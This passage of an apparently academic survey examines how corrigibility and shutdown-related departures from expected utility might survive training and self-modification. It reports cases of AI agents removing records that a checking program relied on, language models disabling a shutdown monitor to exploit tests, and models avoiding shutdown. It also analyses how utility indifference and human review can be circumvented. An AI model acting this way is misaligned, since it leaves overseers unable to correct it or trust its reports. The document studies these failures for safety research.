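This supports Thornley's prediction that an agent with no preference between lifespans will be less willing to pay to change its own. If the training had only made the models more random, their probability of paying would have moved towards 50%. Instead, Qwen's fell from above 50% to well below it, and Llama's, which was already below 50%, fell further. Both models still had a substantial probability of paying. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller model could lengthen its trajectory by influencing a human overseer. Training reduced how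 often it did so from 91% to 47%.

Control prompts showed that the two models had learned somewhat different things. When influencing shutdown would improve the score for every length, Qwen favoured it, as it should under Thornley's theory. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even then, so it had apparently learned something closer to leaving the time of shutdown alone than to having no preference about it. A developer might still welcome the extra caution.

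Researchers disagree to some extent about how far such training should carry over to new situations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses a model by Krakovna and Kramár in which an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its behaviour in training. If one of these functions favours shutting down in a new situation, and the agent cares enough about the distant future, swapping two of the function's rewards produces another that fits the training equally well but favours carrying on in a state the agent can keep returning to. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* replies that real systems learn general features of situations, so an agent that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another. Cullen and colleagues' results are better evidence for this reply, though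 Llama's behaviour shows that what a model learns can carry over in a way its trainers did not intend.

In all of these experiments, the reward favoured the departure throughout training, and the agents had no control over how they changed. The results show that developers can train this kind of departure into simple agents and small language models, but not how long it would survive training for something else.

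### Safety behaviour under later training

Research on ordinary safety training gives some idea of what might happen to a designed departure from expected utility. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and many then train the same models further to solve hard problems by reasoning step by step. Refusals resemble a designed departure in that developers add them for safety and the later training usually rewards something else. They need not depart from expected utility themselves, however, since a utility function can reward refusal.

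Later training often weakens the safety behavior a model has already learned. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reviews several studies in which reasoning models without specific safety training were less safe than the models they were built from. It also cites earlier work in which further training on harmless data made ordinary language models less likely to refuse. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested two reasoning versions of Phi-4 and found that they did well on reasoning benchmarks but significantly worse on safety.

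The data need not contain anything harmful. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the problem in a family of safety-trained models, using 10,000 reasoning examples. A keyword search flagged only 146 of the examples, nearly all because they mentioned the poison ricin in a scientific context. The paper proposes a training penalty to protect the earlier safety behaviour, which would make that behaviour part of what the training selects for.

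A loss of this kind doesn't show that a model considered its refusals errors. The training changes the parameters directly, so the model can't reject the change as Gandhi rejects the pill. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, models trained on harmless reasoning problems reason their way out of their safety training, which is closer to a change of mind. Even there, we can't tell whether better reasoning exposed a weakness in the refusals or the training had already weakened them and the reasoning was an excuse.

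Better reasoning doesn't always make a model less safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, which it takes as evidence that reasoning and self-reflection can make safety behaviour more robust. But it reports that later training, including training a model to imitate a larger one, may systematically weaken safety. It recommends making safety an explicit constraint or a central aim during that training.

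Restoring lost safety behaviour can reduce a model's ability to reason, an effect that *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes as a "safety tax". A developer who mainly wants a high score on reasoning benchmarks may then have a reason to leave the safety behaviour out, whatever the model would prefer. The coin-collecting agents face a similar pressure, because their departure lowers their total earnings.

Overall, the studies give reason to doubt that a departure will survive later training that doesn't reward it. They are weaker evidence about a departure like Thornley's, since none of them tested one. Cullen and colleagues suggest that a lack of preference between lifespans might be easier to instil than full agreement with human values, because it is simple and trainers can easily see which lifespan an agent chose. If so, it might also be easier to check and restore after each round of training.

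### A system that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the self-improving agents in the theorems because it changes its own program. It replaces the proofs that Schmidhuber's theoretical machine requires with tests on programming problems. The system starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model instructions and tools. The agent can edit the surrounding program but not the language model.

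In each round, the system selects an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent examines records of its past attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on a benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were practical. For example, agents learned to replace a few lines instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The changes also helped with a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original program solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the improved one 59.5%.

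These are all improvements in capability, which is all the system selected for. Its agents didn't use their own utility functions to judge successors, and they couldn't edit any values the language model had. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent would protect its goals, but it does show that a system can improve itself considerably while that question remains open.

Zhang and colleagues report one case in which an agent removed a check on its own output. In a separate run, they tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used software tools. A program looked for signs of such claims and scored each agent out of 2. One agent reached 1.67 by honest means. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two rounds of changes by removing the records that the program relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The false claims continued, but the check no longer detected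 them.

The instruction was a restriction the designers had added from outside, and the score did not reward obeying it. To that extent, the case fits the view that a self-improving system will discard anything its objective leaves out. But it doesn't show that the agent regarded the check as a flaw or intended to defeat it. The edit replaced the old records with new ones in a different format, which a programmer might do just to tidy the code. The system keeps a change that raises the score, whatever the reason for it. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see it.

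The main experiment also contained something like the exploration that Everitt and colleagues expected agents to remove. The archive keeps agents with low scores, and any of them may be selected again. This gives up some immediate performance for a possible later gain, which occurred here. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, and a version of the system that kept only the latest working agent made less progress. The agents could not have removed this exploration because they could not edit the code that maintained the archive and selected agents.

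Some related systems do not have that barrier. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A rule in that procedure would be safe from removal only if the system's tests favoured keeping it. Other systems change what the tests reward. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants. A feature whose benefit comes later, such as exploration, should do better under that measure than under a test of the agent's own score, but the measure would not help a safeguard that improves neither the agent's score nor its descendants' scores.

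In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people still chose the benchmarks, designed the archive and supplied the language model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions might rewrite their own training scripts and so change the model itself. Such a system could alter what the model learned in safety training as well as its skills.

### Agents that train themselves

Some language models already learn from data they produce themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested several such models before and after self-training and found that safety declined in all of them. Each round of training weakened the original safety behaviour a little more.

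A gradual loss would be easy to miss if developers compared each version only with the one before. Suppose each round of self-training cuts the number of harmful requests a model refuses by 5%. A test that allows a 5% drop between versions would pass every version, but after ten rounds the model would refuse only about 60% as many requests as it did at the start. Tětek and colleagues constructed a similar slow decline, although their agent chose its successors, while these models did not choose how self-training would change them.

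Self-training can also have the opposite effect. *ThinkSafe* steers a reasoning model towards refusal, has it write its own safety examples, and then trains it on them. The paper reports that this improves safety while largely preserving the ability to reason. Both methods use text the model produced, but *ThinkSafe* selects examples for their safety. Self-training itself therefore seems to matter less than whether the training data is chosen to favour the behaviour developers want to keep.

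## Where a designer could place a departure so that it lasts

Developers can protect a departure by choosing the training data, but this works only while they control the training. Once an agent can modify itself, something in the agent or around it has to keep the departure in place. A designer could rely on the agent's utility function, its preferences about its successors or its own way of choosing, or its standard for judging changes. The designer could also rely on people, either by making the agent defer to them or by having them review its updates.

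### In the utility function

Theorem 16 makes the utility function the obvious place for a departure, but a utility function that rewards reaching a "good enough" level loses the restraint the designer wanted. A departure in inference can survive the rewriting better. Designers had suggested making an AI system believe that nobody would ever press its off button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, objected that "the button will never be pressed" is hard to define in basic terms and that a false belief could have unpredictable effects in a very capable system. He proposed leaving the system's beliefs accurate and changing what it cares about.

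His method needs a chance event, such as noise on a wire that very occasionally erases a signal. Let X be the event that the signal gets through. The designer replaces the utility function U with U′, which gives every world in which X happens the utility of the matching world in which it doesn't:

U′(world with X) = U(matching world without X).

Worlds without X keep their old utility. The system then acts as if X were impossible, while knowing that X is almost certain.

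One use is for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Suppose it gets 5 units of utility for recording an accurate answer, but could instead write an inaccurate one that persuades its readers to give it a larger computer, worth 10 units. Noise erases one message in a billion. With its original utility function, the oracle values the manipulative answer at almost 10 and sends it. With the new one, it counts only what would happen if the noise erased the message. The accurate answer is still worth 5, but the manipulative one is worth nothing because nobody would read it. The oracle therefore answers accurately, even though it knows that someone will almost certainly read the answer.

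An oracle that really believed nobody would read its messages might discover its error, as Agent B did when it checked its forecasts, but Armstrong's oracle has no such false belief. It would also refuse a patch that restored the old utility function, because the patched successor would send the manipulative answer.

The protection has gaps. Omohundro's exceptions still apply, so the oracle might trim its utility function to save storage or change it as part of a bargain. An agent that is indifferent to whether its off button works has no reason to look after the button, and Armstrong notes that it might dismantle the equipment if it needed raw materials. The main drawback is that the system ignores nearly everything that will actually happen. The oracle would give an accurate answer even if doing so caused a bank run, because the bank run happens only in worlds where someone reads the answer,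 and the oracle ignores those worlds.

### In preferences about successors and delegates

A designer might try to preserve a departure by making the agent averse to changing itself. Omohundro imagines a system that feels something like nausea at the thought of editing its source code. He expects the system to treat the aversion as a problem to solve. It might build a proxy agent to do the computations it can't do itself, or add an interpreted layer (a program that runs on top of its original code) and make all its changes there.

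Suppose agent C must choose between a certain 50 units and a gamble worth 100 on average. It compares patches by expected utility and loses 60 units if it edits its own code. If C stays as it is, it gets 50. If it turns itself into a maximiser, it expects 100 − 60 = 40. But if it builds a separate maximiser as a proxy to take the gamble, it expects the full 100. The designer can prevent this by applying the same loss to any maximiser that C builds, so that C does best by staying as it is.

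The penalty also has to be large enough. If the gamble were worth 200 on average, C would accept the loss of 60 and still come out ahead. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) addresses the similar problem of how to stop an agent from creating other agents that would resist correction. It sets the penalty above the difference between the best and worst values that any action could have. If those values run from 0 to 200, a penalty of more than 200 puts every forbidden action below every permitted one.

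This works only if the designer can say which actions are forbidden. Hudson assumes a known list of these actions and leaves fully defining what counts as creating an agent to later work. For now, he suggests that the list could include any action that trains a neural network on a goal that resists correction. An agent could get around that prohibition by hiring an existing maximiser or persuading a person to build one. Thornley's money-making agent builds a robot to fight shutdown, and building it might not involve any training either.

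A broad definition, however, could stop the agent from using harmless software, and a strong preference about successors could absorb too much of its effort. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) warn in *Corrigibility* that an agent required to pass on its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down, much as Bostrom's paperclip counter might keep recounting its paperclips.

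### In preferences about the agent's own way of choosing

An agent may lose nothing by filling a gap in its preferences, so goal-content integrity may not protect the gap. The designer could make the agent value the gap itself, so that filling it would be a loss. Similarly, a quantilizer could prefer futures in which it keeps choosing at random from a shortlist, even if a maximiser would produce equally good outcomes.

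The main theorems don't show whether this would work, because they assume that agents have no such preferences. Everitt and colleagues require the utility function not to depend on rewrites. Hudson proves his results for "basic" goals, which place no value on what goal the agent has. Thornley's proof about shutdown assumes that an agent cares about the results of trying to manipulate its shutdown button, but not about whether it has tried.

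*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that an agent that respects human preferences would not satisfy Thornley's assumption after someone had asked it to shut down. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train agents to dislike manipulating their shutdown buttons. The paper replies that agents would need this training only if they were already inclined to ignore shutdown requests. Both sides accept that an agent could care about how it acts as well as about the outcome, but they disagree about how easily designers could create such an agent.

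Even if training succeeded, the agent might satisfy the preference in a way the designer didn't intend. A quantilizer that values choosing at random could keep its rule for trivial decisions and leave the important ones to a maximiser. The designer would also have to specify which edits preserve the procedure, since an agent that refused every edit would refuse even those that only saved computing time.

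An agent that values its way of choosing for its own sake also has a reason to resist people who want to change how it chooses. Hudson's method for making agents accept correction removes their instrumental reasons to preserve a goal, which come from wanting something else, but not a desire to keep the goal for its own sake.

### In the standard for judging changes

Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains why adding a safeguard to an agent's code is not enough. Suppose that programmers give a paperclip maximiser a function that shuts it down when someone presses a button, but leave its goal unchanged. Once the agent can edit its code, it will work out that the function leads to fewer paperclips and remove it, perhaps secretly. If the agent's goal instead favours shutting down after a press, it has a reason to keep the function, and even to write one if its programmers forgot.

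A designer can apply the same idea to standards that no utility function over outcomes can express, such as the worst-case standard in Schmidhuber's machine or the doubly bounded satisficer's ceiling. But the designer has to check that the standard rules out the change, including over a series of choices. Agent C's rule permits the patch immediately, and the risk-weighted agent's rule favours it when the agent has two gambles ahead of it.

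The cost is that an agent which judges every change by its present standard may also refuse to learn. Armstrong describes an agent that is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake one cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half. By its present, undecided values, this is worth

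0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1,

so it doesn't ask.

The agent could instead judge each possible future by the values it would have in that future. Asking would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent would ask. But it would now have a reason to control what it learned. If it could predict that the answer would be "cake", asking would be worth only 1 and the agent would again stay silent. To prevent this, Armstrong suggests requiring that no action change the probability the agent expects to give to any set of values. He later strengthens the condition so that it holds given any fact the agent might learn, and says it isn't clear how to design an agent that meets it.

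If the agent judged changes to itself by its future values, a designed departure would also lose its protection. A successor without the departure would approve of its own choices, so the present agent would not object to becoming it. A designer therefore has to decide which parts of its standard for judging changes the agent may revise.

### In deference to human judgement

A commenter on Yudkowsky's page about faults that don't correct themselves suggests instead giving the agent a provisional prior and decision theory, and a motive to replace them with whatever people would endorse after reflection. The commenter finds this more promising than working out the right settings in advance. Designers already need ways to make an agent defer to people about values, and could use the same methods for decision theory.

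Yudkowsky replies that this may only move the problem into the agent's model of people. He imagines a designer who has never heard of Pascal's mugging and whose system predicts which actions people would approve of. During training, the system finds that a simple rule, such as adding up everyone's welfare weighted by probability, predicts their approval well. Once the system is powerful, a mugger exploits the rule to make it do something nobody would approve of. He adds that such a failure could be fatal before anyone noticed, and that the commenter seems to assume a reliable way of correcting the system already exists. The commenter answers that the proposal does not depend on superintelligence and seems just as good for existing machine learning systems.

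Soares and colleagues give a similar example. Designers tell an agent to maximise the satisfaction people feel, and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent is willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it will resist being turned off when people want it to stop drugging them, because it is uncertain only about the facts its designers left open.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* is more optimistic about agents that care about people. When someone asks such an agent to shut down, the request is evidence that carrying on could lead to disaster, so the agent may come to prefer shutting down. Hudson objects that an earlier argument of this kind works only if the agent is already trying to promote what people want, and nobody knows how to ensure that.

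Even perfect deference would not determine which departures an agent keeps. People in the lottery experiments often still disagreed about the independence axiom after reflection. An agent that deferred to people's reflective judgement about risk weighting might therefore keep or drop that weighting depending on whom it asked and how.

The AI company Anthropic already asks its Claude models for a more limited kind of deference. Its constitution for the models says that Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct its values and behaviour during the current period of AI development. Further training can weaken other safety behaviour, so a model trained to follow such an instruction may not keep following it.

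### In human review of updates

A departure can also last because the agent cannot remove it, as with exploration in the Darwin Gödel Machine. People could compare every proposed version of a system with the original and reject any that lacked the departure. The agent would not have to value the departure, and people could remove it whenever they decided it was a mistake.

Omohundro doubts that such barriers would hold, because he expects a system to try to work around an operating-system barrier if a change would serve its goals. Soares and colleagues object to relying on barriers at all. They think it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators but can't, because the barrier might be weaker than it looks. They would prefer a system that never looks for a way around it.

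Reviewers might also fail to recognise a harmful change. Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no procedure can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate his safety conditions. The proof relies on the halting problem, which no program can solve because none can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Reviewers can practically check a fixed number of future steps, but this won't detect a violation that comes later. They can also miss a gradual loss if they compare each version only with the one before.

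Careful review slows updates, which gives developers a reason to skip it. It also gives reviewers power. Hudson points out that whoever can correct an AI system's goal could redirect it towards their private interests. He suggests that voluntary commitments, regulation or oversight bodies could limit who may make updates and which ones they may make.

### The cost of protecting a mistake

If an agent has a good reason to refuse a harmful change to its utility function, it has the same reason to refuse a correction. If the designer decides that Agent A's cap of 50 units was a mistake, A will still refuse the patch that removes it.

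Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, despite the usual reasons for resisting. It should not deceive or manipulate them, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Any agents it builds should be corrigible too. Corrigibility would let a designer protect other departures without making mistakes permanent. But it is also a designed feature that a self-improving agent could lose, so the designer has to decide where to place it.

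The paper studies a simple form of corrigibility, the shutdown problem. The programmers have one utility function, U_N, for the agent's normal work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down safely. They want to combine the two so that the agent shuts down on command, maximises U_N when nobody presses the shutdown button, and builds only successors and helpers that also obey shutdown commands.

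Soares and colleagues reject the obvious approach of adding penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button, because the agent would still benefit from influencing its programmers. The penalties would lead it to search for unusual methods that its utility function didn't count as deception.

The reward for shutting down is also hard to set. Suppose the agent expects 100 units from normal work. If it gets only 20 for shutting down, it has a reason to stop the programmers from pressing the shutdown button. If it gets 200, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something so harmful that they rush to the button. A reward of exactly 100 removes both reasons, but only until the amount the agent expects from normal work changes. If it won a lottery and could now expect 500 units, it would again have a reason to prevent shutdown.

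### Utility indifference

Armstrong proposed keeping the two rewards equal by adjusting them as the agent's prospects change, an approach called utility indifference. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, its utility is U_S + f(a), where a is the action it took beforehand and

f(a) = E[U_N, given no press and a] − E[U_S, given a press and a].

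The adjustment, f(a), adds the utility the agent would have expected from normal work and subtracts the utility it expects from U_S. The agent's expected utility is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any normal utility to change the probability of a press. If someone does press it, f(a) is already fixed, so the agent does best by shutting down.

However, the agent won't give up anything to keep its shutdown behaviour either. Suppose it is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. Software that ignores the shutdown button is slightly easier to write, but if someone presses the button, the machinery will keep going and cause serious harm.

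| | Machinery stops after a press | Machinery ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Expected U_N if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Expected U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Adjustment f(a) | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The adjustment cancels the whole penalty of 1,000, so the agent writes software that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so no matter how small the convenience or how great the harm. It would also delete its own shutdown function if that saved even a little effort.

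Before anyone presses the button, the agent acts exactly like a maximiser of U_N that believes nobody will press it. The oracle follows the same pattern, which leads to strange behaviour. In another example from the paper, the agent will get 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 units. Before the toss, the agent could build an arm that presses its button if the coin lands tails. The coin then lands heads in every future where the button is not pressed, so the agent values building the arm at 10 units. A more capable agent might take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown after anything but the best result.

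Fixing the probability of a press at some other number doesn't help. Arbital describes an agent that always gives a press a weight of 25% and no press a weight of 75%. If an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button only if the asteroid hits. By its own calculation, this reduces the chance of an impact to 25%. It could similarly buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

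Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's own version, which uses a chance event, avoids the problem with the machinery but still makes the agent take bad gambles. Armstrong extends it from shutdown to any change of values. When an agent receives a signal to replace utility function u with v, its utility becomes

v − (expected v after the change) + (expected u if noise had blocked the change) + a constant.

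The agent pursues one utility function, u, until it receives the signal to change, and another, v, afterwards. It gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change. But before the signal, it will sacrifice anything it expects to value later for a tiny gain in u. It also might not preserve the machinery for updating its values, and could build sub-agents without it.

Soares and colleagues conclude that requiring an agent to pass on its shutdown behaviour conflicts with requiring it to maximise its normal utility function, U_N, in all other respects. An agent that keeps itself correctable must sometimes give up some normal utility, and the designer has to decide how much.

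### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Hudson lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, and rewards it for not refusing. His example is an agent in a small grid that wants to reach a target. The direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a longer route passes a button that disables such requests. Suppose the direct route scores 10 under the original goal if the agent refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them, while the longer route scores 8. The new goal scores each route as if the agent would refuse, and adds a bonus of, say, 0.1 if it accepts. Going directly and accepting now scores 10.1, compared with 8.1 for the longer route.

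The agent gets this score for each action separately and cares about nothing later, so it has no instrumental reason to preserve its goal. Building the arm in the coin example also gains it nothing, because the score depends on what would happen if the agent refused to shut down, and in that case the coin would still land tails half the time. Hudson proves that the new goal leads to the same performance as the old one until someone requests an update. He extends the result to successors by adding the penalty for creating agents that resist correction. However, the agent has a reason to avoid preventing updates only if doing so would lower its score.

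In grid experiments, this goal usually produced the intended response to shutdown requests, which the alternatives almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to do so. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When their instructions described the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, though they tried to exploit the tests about as often as before. The models could therefore follow such a goal when told to. But Hudson didn't train the goal into them or give them a chance to remove it, so the experiment doesn't test whether the goal would last.

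Nayebi places corrigibility in the standard by which an agent judges every action. His agent has five separate utility functions, which reward it for deferring to people, keeping its off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. He weights each one heavily enough to outweigh all those after it, so no improvement on the task can make up for failing to defer. This avoids the trade that utility indifference permits on the building site, where a slight convenience outweighs any amount of harm. He also gives guarantees for agents that create other agents, and shows that small errors in learning the five functions create only a limited probability of violating the safety conditions. But these guarantees apply only to agents that still use approximately the right functions. They don't cover an agent that someone has modified arbitrarily, and he proves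 that no general check exists for that case.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions whether corrigibility is as hard to achieve as these proposals assume. It reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at DeepMind strengthened the request and explained how to comply, the three models they tested completely stopped resisting shutdown.

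This suggests that some apparent resistance comes from unclear instructions. It is weaker evidence about whether a willingness to shut down would last, because the models could not rewrite themselves or choose their successors. The agent on the building site also responds to its button at first, and the problem starts when it builds something else.

### The six placements compared

| Placement | What protects the departure | How it could be lost | Main cost |
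|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function | The agent judges changes by the utility function that contains it | The rewriting loses the intended restraint, or the agent trims or bargains away part of the function | The agent resists correction, and may ignore consequences in the worlds it doesn't count |
| Preferences about successors and delegates | The agent gives a low value to building anything without it | The agent finds a helper that the definition misses, or a gain larger than the penalty | The agent may avoid useful helpers or spend too much effort checking them |
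| Preferences about its own way of choosing | The agent values the procedure for its own sake | The agent uses the procedure for trivial choices and delegates the rest | The agent has a further reason to resist correction |
| Standard for judging changes | A change that removes the departure fails the test | The standard permits the change, or permits it over a series of choices | The agent may refuse to learn |
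| Deference to human judgement | People endorse the departure and the agent adopts their view | The agent misunderstands what people would endorse, or later training weakens its deference | The result depends on whom the agent consults and how they reach a judgement |
| Human review of updates | People reject versions without it | The system gets around the barrier, or reviewers miss a gradual or delayed loss | Updates take longer, and reviewers gain power that they could misuse |
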